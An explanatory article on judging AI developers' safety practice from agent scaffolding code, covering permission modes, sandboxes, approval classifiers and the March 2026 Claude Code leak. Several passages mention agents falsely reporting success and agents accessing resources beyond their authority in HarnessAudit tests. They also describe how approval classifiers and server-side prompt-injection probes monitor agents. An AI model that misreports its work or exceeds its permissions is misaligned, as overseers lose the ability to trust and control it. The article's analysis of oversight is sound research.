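# Inferring an AI developer's safety practice from its agent scaffolding code

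## What agent scaffolding is and what a reviewer can ask of it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and call other services. Engineers call that software the harness, or scaffolding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others offer agents for programming, and outsiders can read much of the harness code because the developer publishes it or ships it inside the product, or because a copy leaks. Some outsiders infer from this code how seriously the developer takes safety. Whether such a conclusion holds depends on which part of the harness the reviewer has and what kind of claim the reviewer makes.

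### A model plus a harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. The paper examines the source code of eleven agents, from a research program of about 100 lines to OpenAI's Codex, which has roughly 1.1 million.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) offers a stricter definition that works as a test. A system is a harness only if, during a task, it runs a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; gives the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself; manages what enters and leaves the model's context, meaning the text the model can take in at one time; and includes at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The last condition matters most for safety. Ordinary code that refuses a deletion meets it, but an instruction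 to be careful with deletions does not, since the model may not follow it.

(The word has an older use that causes confusion. An *evaluation* harness runs a finished agent against test tasks and scores it, which is a different thing altogether.)

Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven subsystems:

- The agent loop alternates calls to the model with actions, and fixes when to stop and how to recover from errors.
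- Model integration assembles the prompt and handles the traffic with the model's provider.
- Tools and actions define what the agent can do, file editing above all.
- Memory and context management rations the model's limited context and keeps knowledge between sessions.
- Safety and permissions determine what runs, what needs approval and what is forbidden, and isolate the actions that do run.
- Orchestration starts and coordinates further agents, called sub-agents.
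- Extensibility lets users and third parties add tools, instructions and code of their own.

A safety reviewer needs to read the other subsystems as well as the fifth, because they change what the fifth one does. For example, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent running in the background cannot show the user an approval dialog, so a request that would prompt the user in the main session is refused instead.

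### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer types "delete the old log files" into a coding agent on a laptop. The steps below are the ones Claude Code follows. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces them through a copy of the source code that became public in March 2026. Other products order the steps differently or leave some out.

The harness first assembles the context and sends it to the model. The context begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the system prompt covers topics including tool use, safe behaviour and formatting. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the project's own instruction files and the conversation so far.

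The model has no direct access to files, the shell or the network. It can act only by writing a request in a fixed format, which the harness parses and checks. If a user asks for old log files to be deleted, "old" is vague, so the model may first request a listing of the log folder with dates. The harness runs the listing and passes back the result. The model's next reply then names the shell tool and a command to remove, say, forty files. Nothing on the disk has changed at this point, because the harness has not yet run the command.

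Several checks can now apply. A hook is a handler that the user or the user's organisation attaches to a fixed point in the cycle. A hook that runs just before a tool does can block or rewrite the command. A permission rule, enforced by code, allows a tool call, denies it or sends it to a person for approval. Claude Code applies denials first, so a broad denial overrides a narrow permission. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a setting that changes how many actions run without human approval, from read-only to approve-everything. Some modes use an approval classifier, a model that judges the proposed action before a human approver does or in place of one.

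What happens to the log files depends on the mode, so the same code can give quite different results for the same five-word request. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the modes against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026. In Manual mode, the harness normally asks the programmer before it runs the command. In Accept Edits, it runs a short list of file commands, including deletion, without asking, as long as the files are inside the working directory. In Don't Ask, it refuses anything it would otherwise have asked about. In auto mode, the classifier decides instead of the programmer.

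An approved command may still run inside a sandbox, where the operating system or a container limits the files and networks it can reach. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, reduces the arrangement to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it has to ask. The answers are independent, so if the log folder is outside the sandbox's writable area, the deletion fails even though the programmer approved it.

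The harness then returns the result to the model as text, which may be an error, a denial with its reason, or confirmation that forty files were deleted. A denial does not end the run, and the model can propose something safer on the next pass. The loop normally stops when the model replies without a tool request, typically with a sentence reporting that the logs are deleted. That sentence is also model output and can be false. According to Macedo, the central failure that harnesses exist to catch is an agent that hits an obstacle and falsely reports success.

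### Local code, server code and training

The harness code that outsiders obtain is usually the part that runs on the user's machine. Other parts run on the developer's servers, and a reviewer can miss them entirely. For example, Anthropic's glossary mentions a server-side probe that, in auto mode, scans tool results for suspicious content to defend against prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in a file or web page to redirect the agent). Local code might show that tool results leave the user's machine, but it could not show what the probe catches.

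Liu and colleagues found that the local code loads the approval classifier's instructions, including a separate template for Anthropic's own staff, but the package does not include the model that receives them. In a cloud session, the tools run by default on machines that Anthropic manages rather than on the programmer's computer. The session starts from a fresh copy of the project and does not load the settings in the programmer's home folder, so a personal rule against deletions stored there has no effect.

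Training is a third source of behaviour, and it doesn't appear in the harness code. If the agent responds to "delete the old log files" by asking which files count as old, the cause may be a line in the system prompt, a habit the model acquired in training, or both. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program. The amount of safeguarding in a harness therefore doesn't show how cautious the model is, and a reviewer who sees the agent behave well may credit the harness for behaviour that came from training.

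Anthropic's documentation on permissions makes the same distinction. Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Soldani builds on this distinction with a four-layer scheme in which instructions are advisory, while permission rules, the sandbox and operating-system isolation are enforced. He attributes most loss of control to people mistaking the advisory layer for an enforced one. Reviewers can make that mistake too. A stern instruction about deletions in a system prompt is good evidence of what the developer wanted, but fairly weak evidence of what the agent will do.

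### Four levels of claim

Say a reviewer finds, somewhere in the code, a function that inspects shell commands before they run. Four claims suggest themselves:

1. *Code*: the code contains a check on shell commands.
2. *Product*: the product blocks dangerous shell commands.
3. *Practice*: the developer tests its checks adversarially, meaning that people or programs routinely try to defeat them.
4. *Intent*: the developer cares about user safety.

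Each claim after the first needs evidence that the one before it did not, and a reviewer can easily move from the first to the fourth in a single paragraph without supplying it.

The claim about code needs an exact location in an identified version. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) is a good example. It compares 13 open-source agents, each fixed at one recorded version, and ties its findings to file paths and line numbers so that readers can check them.

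To assess the claim about the product, the reviewer has to know whether the function runs, in which modes, and whether it recognises the commands that matter. Even with about 512,000 lines of Claude Code, Liu and colleagues state that source code "cannot confirm design intent, enabled production flags, runtime prevalence, or unshipped behavior". (Flags are switches that turn a piece of code on or off, and a developer can set some of them remotely.) Soldani checked every statement about the product against Anthropic's official documentation, but warns that documentation describes intended behaviour, from which a running installation can diverge. The UT Austin slides list, among common misunderstandings, the belief that a rule denying one deletion command means the agent can never delete files.

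So someone has to run the product and look at more than its final answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test framework called HarnessAudit for this purpose. They ran ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks and recorded every tool call, resource access and message between agents, through channels that the agents could neither see nor alter. Whether an agent completed a task was a poor guide to whether it did so safely. A run could end in a correct, harmless answer after the agent had accessed resources it had no authority to use. Similarly, the log-file agent might truthfully report forty deletions after also opening a folder of passwords. The method carries over to a particular product on a particular laptop, but the violation rates do not, because the researchers wrote the permission policies and simulated many of the services.

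Practice is harder to infer, because it concerns what people do repeatedly and a single copy of the code records one moment. Comparing copies over time helps somewhat. Barbaste and colleagues compared their April 2026 copies of eight systems with the July versions. In Google's Gemini CLI, work on the policy engine and on defences against tampered add-ons dominated the releases in between. That is decent evidence that engineers spent time on safety code, but it doesn't show whether or how often anyone attacked the checks, or what happened when a check failed. To learn that, a reviewer needs test suites aimed at the checks, records of vulnerabilities found and fixed, reports of attack exercises, or accounts from people who took part.

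Good safety code also need not come from the developer's own safety work. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted the names of Claude Code's hook events almost verbatim, and that Hermes, an open-source agent, has an approval check whose comments credit Codex. A well-designed check may therefore be better evidence of a competitor's engineering process than of the process at the company that shipped it.

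Intent is the hardest thing to infer from the code. A developer might add a check on shell commands because it cares about its users, fears lawsuits, has a large customer who insisted, or wants to sell agents that run unattended. Liu and colleagues describe five human values behind Claude Code's design, including safety, but they took these values from Anthropic's documents and its staff's public statements and then traced them in the code. The code fits the stated values, but it is not independent evidence of them.

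Missing controls are just as hard to interpret. Pi, a deliberately minimal open-source agent, ships without a sandbox, and its documentation argues that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That may be a sound reason or an excuse, but a reviewer who only counted sandboxes would not know that a reason had been given. A drop in approval prompts is also ambiguous. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of them, and responded with sandboxing and classifiers that let the agent work with fewer interruptions. A reviewer who saw fewer prompts in a newer version might infer that the company had stopped caring about safety, when its stated motive was to improve it. Fewer interruptions also make the product more pleasant to use, so safety may not be the only motive. Evidence about intent has to come from internal documents, testimony, or decisions in which the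 developer gave something up for safety.

### Who draws these conclusions, and what depends on them

Security researchers mostly need the first two levels. A suspicious function is a lead, and it becomes a reportable flaw once they show that the running product misbehaves. Researchers who catalogue agents for the public also work at the product level. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists the product as closed source and gives its autonomy as a range, because it is close to a simple chatbot in one mode and takes several steps without approval in another.

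Journalists have the strongest incentive to make claims at the upper levels, because "the company does not take safety seriously" is more newsworthy than "the code contains a function". A mistaken claim at those levels can harm a firm that did nothing wrong or reassure readers who should be worried.

Customers, whose own files and credentials are at stake, have narrower questions. Soldani's list for an organisation adopting Claude Code includes which permission mode each group of staff starts in, whether the sandbox is compulsory, and whether the agent may run unattended. A well-supported product claim is enough to answer these questions, provided that it concerns the configuration the customer will use.

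Auditors want records of what happened. Claude Code can export its permission decisions and mode changes, and Soldani points out that an organisation can answer an auditor only if it has switched this export on. Regulators have to judge whether a company meets its obligations, which depends largely on what it does in practice, so they need records that outsiders can examine. According to Liu and colleagues, Claude Code's permission checks can be audited internally through saved session transcripts, but not yet externally in the forms envisaged in the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A regulator with only the source code could confirm that the check on shell commands exists, but would have no record of the commands it stopped.

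## Obtaining the code and establishing what it is

Reviewers obtain harness material from public repositories, shipped packages, prompts the developer publishes, prompts outsiders extract, and leaks. The source largely determines what they can prove about the material's origin, version and completeness. These sources are listed roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest, although a shipped package is better evidence than a repository on one important point.

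### Public repositories

The best place to start is a public repository on a site such as GitHub, because it includes the code's history. Git, the software that keeps this history, gives each saved change (a commit) an identifier calculated from its contents. Two reviewers who cite the same identifier are therefore reading the same files, and either can fetch the code as it stood on an earlier date. Barbaste and colleagues could identify public code in this way for all of their eleven systems except Claude Code.

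The history is also a check on dates that circulate elsewhere. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, cloned 246 open-source repositories to get each one's real first commit date. Codex shows why this is worth the trouble. Reed (2026), in *OpenAI opens Codex Harness under Apache-2.0 on August 20*, reported that OpenAI open-sourced the harness on that day, but Barbaste and colleagues had already compared its April source code with its July release. OpenAI may well have announced something in August, but a reviewer who took the date of the news for the start of the public record would miss months of it. (First commit dates have a trap of their own. A developer can write code in private and publish the history later, so the first commit may be older than the first day on which outsiders could read it.)

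A repository doesn't prove that the developer built the installed program from it. The repository also leaves out server-side material. OpenAI now delivers Codex's model-specific prompts from its servers, so it can change them without releasing a new version or updating the repository.

A repository can also have a product's name but contain little of its code. Anthropic has a public repository called claude-code, but the program is closed source. PiunikaWeb (2026) described one copy of that repository as containing only skills (packaged instructions for the agent), examples and documentation.

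### Which harnesses are open

Openness moved in both directions during 2026. By the autumn the position was as follows:

| Harness | Developer | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Public repository; some prompts come from OpenAI's servers |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral | Public repository |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Public repository |
| Antigravity CLI | Google | Compiled program only |
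| Claude Code | Anthropic | Shipped program and documentation; readable source only through leaks |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | Public repository since August 2026 |
| Grok Build | xAI | Compiled program and documentation |

Google announced in May that Antigravity CLI would succeed Gemini CLI. On June 18 it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers, though enterprise customers keep access and updates. Google has not published Antigravity CLI's source code. A reviewer can still read Gemini CLI's code, but it is now evidence of what Google used to ship to most users.

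DeepSeek released its harness on August 13 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse, according to Hyrax's *DeepSeek Harness Admits Prompt Injection by Design* (2026). The first release was a preview for developers, as TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) reported the next day. By October, DeepSeek was offering a worldwide public preview with a desktop application. Every capability of the harness, including the sandbox, is a plugin that the user can swap, so two installations of the same version can have quite different safeguards.

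### Shipped packages

The package that a user downloads is better evidence of which code runs on the user's machine than any repository is, because the user gets the package's code even if the two differ. The package comes from the developer's own account on a software registry or from the developer's website, and it has a version number.

The package is worse on most other questions, because it has no history and the build process usually strips out the comments in which engineers explain the code. The build also replaces descriptive names with short, arbitrary ones, so a function that inspects shell commands may be named with a single letter. Compiled programs such as Antigravity CLI are even harder to read. It is especially hard to show that such code lacks a check, because a reviewer who can't find one may have failed to recognise it.

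### Published and extracted prompts

When a developer publishes a system prompt, the reviewer knows who wrote it and usually when, but can't be sure whether a particular user's session used that text. Mistral, for example, tests versions of Vibe's prompt against one another from its servers, so different users may get different instructions in the same week. This is easier to check with DeepSeek's harness. According to DeepSeek, each session's log records everything the model receives, including system prompts, so a reviewer can compare the published text with what the model received on a given day.

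Extracted prompts come in two kinds that deserve very different amounts of trust. Some outsiders copy the text from the program's files, so anyone with the same version can check it. Others publish a model's account of its own instructions. The model may paraphrase, omit a passage, merge two rules, or invent a rule that sounds like something a developer would write. Fluent, well-organised text is not evidence of accuracy, since models write that way even when they are wrong.

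The usual remedy is to look for agreement between independent copies. Reposts of one extraction count as a single copy, so the reviewer has to trace each copy to the person who obtained it, and should prefer copies from different accounts and sessions. Even then, two copies from the same model can share an error. A word-for-word match in a long, oddly worded passage is much more convincing than a similar gist, which proves little because a model asked twice may well invent the same plausible rule both times.

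A match with text the developer has published is even better evidence, but if an old published prompt was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce that prompt instead of the current one.

Two extracted copies of a prompt can differ even if both are genuine. They may come from different dates or models, or the developer may have been testing two versions. So a reviewer should give the date, product and model for every extracted prompt, and label a sentence that appears in only one copy as unconfirmed. Such a sentence is usually too weak as evidence to support a criticism.

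### The Claude Code exposure of March 2026

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the registry where programmers download JavaScript software. The package included a source map of about 60 megabytes, a debugging file that links compressed code to its readable original and can contain that original in full. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, posted about the file on X, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub. The code came to about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files.

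Accounts differ on where the readable code was. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reported that the debugging file, a source map, pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, whereas PiunikaWeb reported that anyone could reconstruct the source from the map. Both may be true. Someone checking a copy today can match it to the package if it was rebuilt from the map, but a copy of the archive needs separate evidence that it came from Anthropic's storage.

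Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The spokesperson also said that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and that Anthropic was taking measures to prevent a repeat.

Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that the release process had a few manual steps and that the team got one of them wrong. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by the vendor of a competing agent, instead repeats The Hacker News's explanation that the leak came from a known bug in Bun, the software on which Claude Code is built. The bug caused Bun to serve source maps when it should have left them out. Cherny's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand, though the mistake and the bug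 could have combined.

It was also the second such leak. In February 2025 an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code, and Anthropic withdrew the software. The following month, Anthropic (2025) sent GitHub a takedown notice for a project whose readme described it as built from code "extracted from the official Claude Code package". GitHub applied the notice to a network of 15 repositories.

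The takedowns of 2026 were far larger. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website removes material when the copyright owner sends it a notice, without waiting for a court. In 2014, GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* required owners to investigate and name each fork (a linked copy of a repository), so that non-infringing copies would stay up. In 2026, the network of forks had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the original, so GitHub disabled the whole network of over 8,100 repositories.

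Programmers then reported takedown notices against forks of Anthropic's own public repository, which contained none of the leaked code. Cherny called those notices unintentional. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, and that GitHub could reinstate the rest.

The 8,100 figure counts disabled repositories, but Jenkins's title presents it as a count of notices. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* relayed an early Wall Street Journal account in which all the repositories were copies or adaptations of the leaked code. A reviewer who cited either as a measure of how far the code had spread, or of how aggressively Anthropic pursued it, would be using a wrong number.

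### What a packaging error shows about safety engineering

Some commentators immediately drew conclusions about safety. Axios pointed out that Anthropic, which markets itself as the safety-first AI lab, had shipped its source code to the public. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* presented the leak as ironic because the company's documentation stresses permission prompts, read-only defaults and sandboxing.

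The contrast is weaker than it looks. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness on purpose, and that is not usually considered a safety failure, so outsiders being able to read harness code is not a safety failure in itself. Anthropic had decided to keep its code private and failed to do so, which is a failure of release engineering and has no direct bearing on whether Claude Code asks before it deletes a folder.

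There is fairly good evidence about Anthropic's release engineering itself. The same product leaked in the same general way twice in about thirteen months, so whatever Anthropic changed after February 2025 did not prevent a recurrence. Nolan also reports that, only days before the second leak, Anthropic had inadvertently left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. These three lapses support a claim about the company's practice in handling confidential material during this period, not only about one build.

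The cause is less clear. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security whom Fortune asked to review the leak, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, and that the strict process usual at large companies "wasn't in place". Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. If so, the safeguards failed to catch a 60-megabyte debugging file, which arguably reflects worse on the company than one person's shortcut would. Paz was inferring the release process from the leak, and Anthropic was defending itself, so neither account can substitute for the release records.

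The packaging error may be relevant to safety because the release process that let a debugging file through also delivers fixes to the permission checks, and similar mistakes could affect those fixes. To show that they have, a reviewer would need examples of releases that went out with a safety fix missing or a protection switched off, because the source map alone doesn't show this.

### Fixing the identity of a copy

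Before drawing any conclusion from a copy, the reviewer should establish exactly what it is. The work is dull and takes an hour or two:

1. Save the files unchanged, and write down where they came from, who posted them and on what date.
2. Calculate a hash of each file or archive. This is a short string computed from the contents, which in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. A second reviewer can then confirm that both are reading the same thing.
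3. Record the commit identifier or package version. For a harness made of plugins, record the installed plugins too. Hyrax, a vendor of automated code review, also lists the model route and the permission policy, without which nobody can reproduce an audit.
4. Compare the copy with the program that the developer shipped under the same version number.
5. Note how far the current release has moved on.

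The fourth step takes some judgement. Compression destroys function names, but error messages, setting names and passages of prompt text usually survive, so a reviewer can search the shipped package for a sample of these from the copy. A high rate of matches shows that the copy is broadly genuine. Someone could still have made a small change to one function, so the reviewer has to compare line by line any function that the argument depends on.

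This comparison is harder for the leaked Claude Code because Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88. A reviewer without a saved copy of that package can compare the leak only with the public versions before and after it, 2.1.87 and 2.1.89, so a difference might be tampering or an ordinary change between versions.

The takedown notices help a little. In the 2025 notice, Anthropic swore under penalty of perjury that the information was accurate, and described the files as copies of its own work. This is about the best authentication a leak can get. The mass takedown of 2026 is much weaker evidence because it included repositories that contained no leaked code, so a reviewer can't assume a copy was genuine because GitHub disabled it.

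Copies that surfaced after the takedowns need more suspicion. A reader of Kilo's timeline warned that nothing guarantees they are authentic or untampered with. Kilo also relays a report that attackers had registered lookalike npm packages aimed at people trying to compile the leaked code. Building and running a copy on a machine that holds credentials is a bad idea, though reading one is less risky.

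Claw-Code is a rewrite of the leaked program rather than a copy. The developer Sigrid Jin had OpenAI's Codex produce it in Python. It may reproduce the general architecture, but a flaw or safeguard in it could have come from Jin or Codex. According to its licence notice, OpenClaude (2026), another derivative, contains both code derived from Claude Code and its contributors' own changes, so a reviewer would have to separate the two before attributing anything to Anthropic.

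People often skip the fifth step. Barbaste and colleagues recorded the shipping program at version 2.1.206 in July 2026, and Anthropic's public *Changelog* has since reached 2.1.251. The entries for that release list fixes for file tools that could reach outside the approved location after the permission check and for search tools that did not apply some denial rules. The March code therefore can't show how either check works now.

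The changelog doesn't fill the gap, since it contains only Anthropic's own descriptions of its changes, and Barbaste and colleagues decline to treat it as source evidence. They distinguish inventories, such as the number of tools or which features exist, from descriptions of basic structure. Inventories go out of date in weeks, while the structural descriptions have so far held up. Other reviewers could adopt this distinction, and they should date every inventory claim.

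### Whether to work from leaked code

Anthropic has not licensed the code for general reuse, and an accidental publication does not change that. In its 2025 notice, the company answered "No" when asked whether an open-source licence covers the work. *Is Claude Code Open Source?* quotes a licence file that reserves all rights and refers users to Anthropic's commercial terms.

Two legal arguments support the opposite conclusion. The first is that copyright may not protect the code. Jenkins cites reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, and US law denies protection to works that a machine creates autonomously. It is unclear whether Anthropic's engineers used the model as a tool and contributed enough human authorship for the code to qualify for protection.

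The second argument is fair use under US law; other countries' rules differ. US courts have allowed some copying to make products compatible, but Jenkins concludes that it is legally untested whether those precedents would cover Claw-Code. A reviewer who quotes a few lines to criticise them has a better case than someone who ships a competing product, because US law names criticism and research among the purposes of fair use. Hosting the whole archive is riskier, and a safety review seldom requires it.

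The ethical case against reading the code is that Anthropic did not consent to its publication, and Paz warned that details of the company's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards. But users give a coding agent access to their files and credentials, so they have a strong interest in knowing how it behaves. Kilo argues that users should be able to read every line of such a program, though Kilo also sells an agent and uses its openness as a selling point. Thousands of people had the code within a day, so one more careful reader adds little harm, although publishing a working attack would add a great deal. A reviewer who finds a flaw should report it to the developer first, however the code became public.

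Researchers disagree about whether to use leaked code. Rombaut left Claude Code out because Anthropic had not published its source. This kept every finding checkable but omitted one of the most widely used agents. Liu and colleagues based their study on the leaked code. Barbaste and colleagues included the snapshot but called it "the weakest link on reproducibility", and suggested testing their claims against Anthropic's public development kit and the behaviour of the released program.

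That last suggestion is probably the best policy for a safety review. A reviewer can use the leak to decide where to look, then check the point against the shipped package, the documentation or a test. If any of these confirms it, the published claim no longer depends on the leak. Otherwise, the reviewer can still report it as a finding about a March 2026 snapshot whose chain of custody is uncertain.

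Leaks also distort comparisons between companies. Outsiders have searched half a million lines of Anthropic's code for faults, but they have no comparable source for Antigravity CLI or Grok Build. Even if all three products were equally safe, one would expect a longer list of known problems in Claude Code.

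## Working out what the code leaves out

Once a reviewer knows which version a copy comes from, they can work out how much of the product it contains. A safeguard may be missing from the copy because the developer never built it, the build process removed it, it runs on a server, or the model learned it in training. A reviewer can also wrongly conclude that a safeguard is in use, since a copy can contain complete code that never runs for a given customer.

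A coverage table lists the product's safety controls, where each one runs, and whether outsiders can see its code. It is best to fill in the table before forming a view of the developer, because someone who already suspects carelessness tends to read every gap as confirmation.

### Building the table

The reviewer starts with the controls visible in the code, such as permission rules, checks on shell commands and the sandbox. The reviewer then looks for signs of controls that the code only refers to, which are flag names, files that the program loads but that are missing from the reviewer's copy, functions that always return the same answer, and requests to the developer's servers. Finally, the reviewer reads the documentation and release notes, because a control that runs entirely on a server may leave no recognisable trace in the client, the part of the harness on the user's machine.

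Each control then gets one or more of five labels:

- *Active by default*: it runs in a new installation whose settings nobody has changed.
- *Optional*: the code is there, but a user or administrator has to turn it on.
- *Behind a feature flag*: the code runs only if the developer has switched it on, in the build or remotely.
- *Stub*: an empty stand-in occupies the place of code that the developer removed from the build.
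- *Server-side*: the developer's servers run it, where outsiders can't see it.

Many controls need more than one label. In March 2026, the approval classifier in Claude Code's auto mode was optional, depended on remote flags and used a model on Anthropic's servers. Labels also go out of date. Anthropic's documentation now says auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283. Every row therefore needs a version number and sometimes a subscription plan.

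### Traces of removed and switchable code

Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, which can drop any code behind a switched-off flag when it builds the program. One analyst counted more than 90 such flags in the March snapshot. A reviewer with readable source code can see each flag's name and the condition attached to it, but the shipped package usually lacks the whole branch, including any text that a search might find. A reviewer who searches the package for a control and doesn't find it therefore can't conclude that the developer never wrote it.

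Stubs are easier to spot, because the function's name suggests real work but the function always returns the same value. Missing files are another clue. Claude Code Internals' *YOLO Classifier*, an anonymous analysis of the snapshot, found that the auto-mode classifier's prompt comes from three template files that the source doesn't include. Users can recover part of the missing text from the product itself, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a command that prints the default rules. Reviewers should look for documented ways to get a text before they record it as unavailable.

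For each remote flag, the code contains the flag's name and a built-in default value. Claude Code handles its flags with GrowthBook, an open-source tool for switching features on and off and running A/B tests. Trevor explains in *Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code* that Anthropic can give different values to different accounts, organisations or test groups, and change them without releasing a new version. One of these flags turns the auto-mode classifier on or off. According to Anthropic, a program that fetches no flags uses the built-in default for each. A reviewer can therefore report the default with confidence, but can't tell from the code which value a connected user received.

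This matters for the common safety question of what happens when a check breaks. A check fails closed if the action is refused when the check crashes, times out or returns nonsense, and fails open if the action is allowed. Claude Code Internals found that the response to a failed classifier request depended on a remote flag. Claude Code refused the action under the flag's default value and asked the user under the other, so neither value let the action through without review. The snapshot therefore supports the claim that the classifier fails closed by default, but not that it always does.

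Remote settings can also explain apparent contradictions. The same analysis found that the classifier used the session's model unless a remote setting or an internal override specified another, whereas Anthropic wrote that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both can be true if Anthropic was sending a remote setting that specified Sonnet 4.6.

### Instructions and policies that arrive later

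Codex's server-delivered prompts are easy to misquote. Barbaste and colleagues found old prompt templates in the source tree that no code referred to. The working instructions are in a list of models, with one set for each model. Codex ships with a copy of this list as a fallback and refreshes it from OpenAI's servers. A reviewer can recognize this arrangement from the client code that requests the list and reads instructions from it, but could still quote an abandoned template or the fallback instead of the live version. Before quoting a prompt, the reviewer should check that the program loads it.

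Administrator policies also come from outside the program. A company can use them to force settings on its employees' copies of Claude Code, including whether auto mode is available. Anthropic's servers can deliver these policies when the program starts or at an hourly check. According to Anthropic's documentation, some changes take effect only after the developer using the program accepts them in a dialog. The client code contains the hourly request and the dialog, but not the policy or its author's name.

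Trevor discusses the hourly check and Anthropic's own flags together, as one layer of remote control, but different parties control them. Anthropic sets the flags, while the customer's administrators write the policy, even when Anthropic's servers store it. A reviewer who missed this could blame Anthropic for a restriction that an employer chose.

Controls can also move out of view between versions. In the March snapshot, the client assembled the request to the classifier, so a reader could see which parts of the conversation it included. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now check actions as part of the ordinary request to the model. If the server accepts a session for review but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. A reader could look in the current client for the code that handles the server's responses, but not for the reasoning behind a verdict.

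Safeguards trained into the model leave the least evidence in the harness, only the absence of a rule one might expect. Barbaste and colleagues found no instruction to refuse harmful requests in the prompts of the eleven systems they studied. They concluded that developers rely on the model's training and any provider policies to handle misuse. That is plausible, but the prompts would look the same if a developer had never thought about misuse. The table should include a row for trained safeguards, but its evidence has to come from tests of the model or documents about its training.

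### Example: the decoy tools

The March snapshot contained a feature to counter competitors who might record Claude Code's traffic to train their own models. The client could ask Anthropic's servers to add decoy tools to the system prompt. These tools did not exist, so their descriptions would contaminate the competitor's training data. Readers of the leak noticed the feature quickly and could easily have concluded that Anthropic gives its users fake tools.

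According to an analyst who traced the code, the client made this request only if four conditions held:

1. Anthropic had switched the feature on when it built the program.
2. The session had started in the command-line program.
3. The session used Anthropic's own service rather than another provider's.
4. A remote flag was on for that session.

A reviewer can check the build condition against the shipped package, because Bun would have dropped the code if the switch had been off. The user can say how the session started and which service it used. But Anthropic supplied the flag's value, and the code can't show what it was for a particular person on a particular day. Even if all four conditions held, the client only sent a request, which Anthropic's servers then handled.

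The snapshot supports the claim that Anthropic wrote code to request decoy tools. A reviewer would need records of real sessions or a statement from Anthropic to claim that the product used them, and a record from one account wouldn't establish that it used them for other accounts. The feature also doesn't belong in a table of safety controls, because it was meant to protect Anthropic's model from imitation, not to protect users' files.

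### Example: the missing classifier

Another analyst examined a file in the snapshot called bashClassifier. The analyst wrote that in the build for Anthropic's staff, this file used a model to check whether a shell command was safe, while in the public build it was a stub that always returned "disabled". The analyst inferred that Anthropic's employees had a safety layer that paying customers lacked, and suggested this was because Anthropic had apparently decided that the risks of using one model to check another were acceptable internally but not externally.

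The stub is real, but the snapshot also contained a file called yoloClassifier, which Claude Code Internals identified as the auto-mode classifier and measured at about 1,495 lines. ("YOLO" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking.) In a header comment in *source dump of claude code*, a hosted copy of the leak, Anthropic's engineers wrote that bashClassifier does "semantic Bash command matching" and yoloClassifier does security classification. The public source therefore contained the code for a model-based safety check, but in a different file from the one the analyst was reading.

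The release history shows that some customers could already use it:

- On March 24, a week before the leak, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview for customers on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days.
- Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) places the launch in versions 2.1.83 to 2.1.85. The leaked version was 2.1.88.
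- On July 10, Anthropic declared auto mode generally available to all users.
- On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, under a change announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) recorded the launch on the day, which helps because a company can edit its own pages afterwards. Trevor read the same leaked code as the analyst, but had also read Anthropic's engineering post about the classifier and did not make the analyst's mistake.

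Anthropic launched a model-based check for customers a week before the leak, which contradicts the suggested motive. The claim about a missing safety layer is still partly right, because many customers probably had no model reviewing their commands on the day of the leak, and the staff build had a function that the public build lacked.

It is unclear whether that function made staff safer. Software that matches commands by meaning could block dangerous ones, or it could recognise commands the user had already allowed and spare them another prompt. The function may also have been missing from the public build because it was still being tested internally. Anthropic tested the auto-mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and Barbaste and colleagues found that a prompt section forbidding false reports of passing tests went to internal builds first. For auto mode, this looks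 much more like staged testing than a staff privilege. That history doesn't establish what happened to the stubbed function, so the reviewer should leave the question open.

### A completed table

This table covers the leaked version, 2.1.88, as of the end of March 2026. The last column gives a conclusion that the evidence in that row does not support.

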